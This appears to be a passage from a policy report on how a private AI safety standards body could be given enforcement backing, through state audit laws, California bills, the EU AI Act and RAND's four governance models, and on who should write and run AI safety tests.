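States can supply some of the pressure that the federal government does not. Under an audit law like the one in Illinois, a developer would have to accept outside checks even if it left a private industry body. The law also gives auditors steadier business, since developers can't stop buying audits. But if the developer chooses its auditor, the auditor still has a reason to be lenient.

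Two California bills take other approaches. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers' safety work, and certification would give a developer a defence in some lawsuits over harm. This would give a body such as the Standards Authority real backing, because a developer that lost its certificate would also lose the defence. A large AI accident could lead to billions of dollars in claims, so the certificate might be worth more than any fine the body could impose. But several bodies might compete to certify the same developers, and the most lenient would attract the most business.

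AB 1405, also introduced in 2025, would have the auditors enrol with the state and let people report an auditor's misconduct. That would partly answer Desai's question, but it would not affect a developer that quit a private body.

Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 aimed at blocking state regulation of AI. Amodei wants Congress to set minimum requirements and let states go further, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on his proposals. Government agencies or licensed private firms would carry out compulsory tests, and the government could block a model whose safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. Congress had passed no such law by early December.

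The European Commission has the strongest powers of any government body in this field. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information from the developer of a powerful general-purpose model, examine the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it in Europe. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

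The Act also shows how a law can support voluntary rules. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing and following a code of practice. Meta refused to sign in 2025, but the Act still binds it, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties. If the Commission accepted the Standards Authority's tests as evidence of compliance, a company that left the Authority would at least have to produce other evidence in Europe. But the Commission might be reluctant to rely on a body created by three American companies.

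| Source of backing | What it could do to a developer that left a private body |
|---|---|
| White House accord | Embarrass it |
| FTC | Penalise it for breaking existing law, but not for leaving |
| State audit law | Keep requiring audits |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | Take away a legal defence, if the developer lost its certificate |
| California's AB 1405, as introduced | Nothing, because it covers auditors |
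| European AI Act | Fine it or restrict its models for breaking the Act, member or not |

Wider international agreements add little enforcement. At a meeting organised by the French president in November, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, signed a text supporting independent assessments. Libnanews (2026) reports that the French announcement included no timetable or penalties.

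### RAND's four models

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organisation, address the narrower problem of how to stop outsiders from stealing or tampering with advanced models. They studied seven sets of security rules in American industries, including nuclear power and chemicals, and interviewed experts. From this they drew up three schemes for checking that AI developers follow common standards, and a fourth approach that relies on voluntary cooperation.

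The table gives their ratings, with the nearest arrangement in December 2026 added in the last column.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood that firms comply | Success in keeping costs to industry low | Nearest arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low | European AI Act |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium | None |
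| Certification by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | High | Planned Standards Authority |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | High | White House accord |

The ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the reasons behind them fit the record of other industries. Mitch and colleagues expect an industry-run scheme to set softer standards so that companies will join, which is what critics said of the American Petroleum Institute. But they also think developers may take rules more seriously if they helped write them.

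The second approach deserves more attention than it has had. Federal officials could adopt it through purchasing rules, without a new law from Congress. A developer would have to undergo an outside assessment before selling to the government, and would lose that business if it failed to correct its faults. But this would give the government no leverage over a company that didn't want federal contracts, and officials who depended on a model might hesitate to drop it.

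### Who should write the tests

The Council on Foreign Relations article urges the designers of a FINRA-style body to separate three jobs from the start. One group would define what counts as safe, another would build shared testing equipment, and others would carry out the tests. It says AI companies should not pay for the definitions, though they could pay for the equipment.

This is stricter than INPO, which writes its own standards with the industry's help and money. That arrangement is less risky for INPO because the NRC writes separate, binding rules for the same plants. The Standards Authority's rules might be the only detailed ones an American developer has to meet, so it matters more who pays the people who write them. The proposal is also compatible with Hassabis's point about cost, because writing a standard costs much less than the computing power needed to test a large model.

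The Council paper also warns that the body would become a target for spies. It would have early access to every leading company's models and would learn what each could be made to do. INPO holds sensitive information about reactors, but a thief couldn't use it to copy one. A tester that held a copy of a model would have to protect it as well as the developer does. If it tested models only on the developer's own computers, it would depend on the developer to show it everything.

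The hardest problem they raise is measurement. INPO can compare a plant with dozens of similar plants and decades of records, but AI developers have no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model is. A model can also change after it passes a test, so a certificate issued in March may not describe the model customers are using in June. Embedded evaluators could keep checking after release if the company let them stay.
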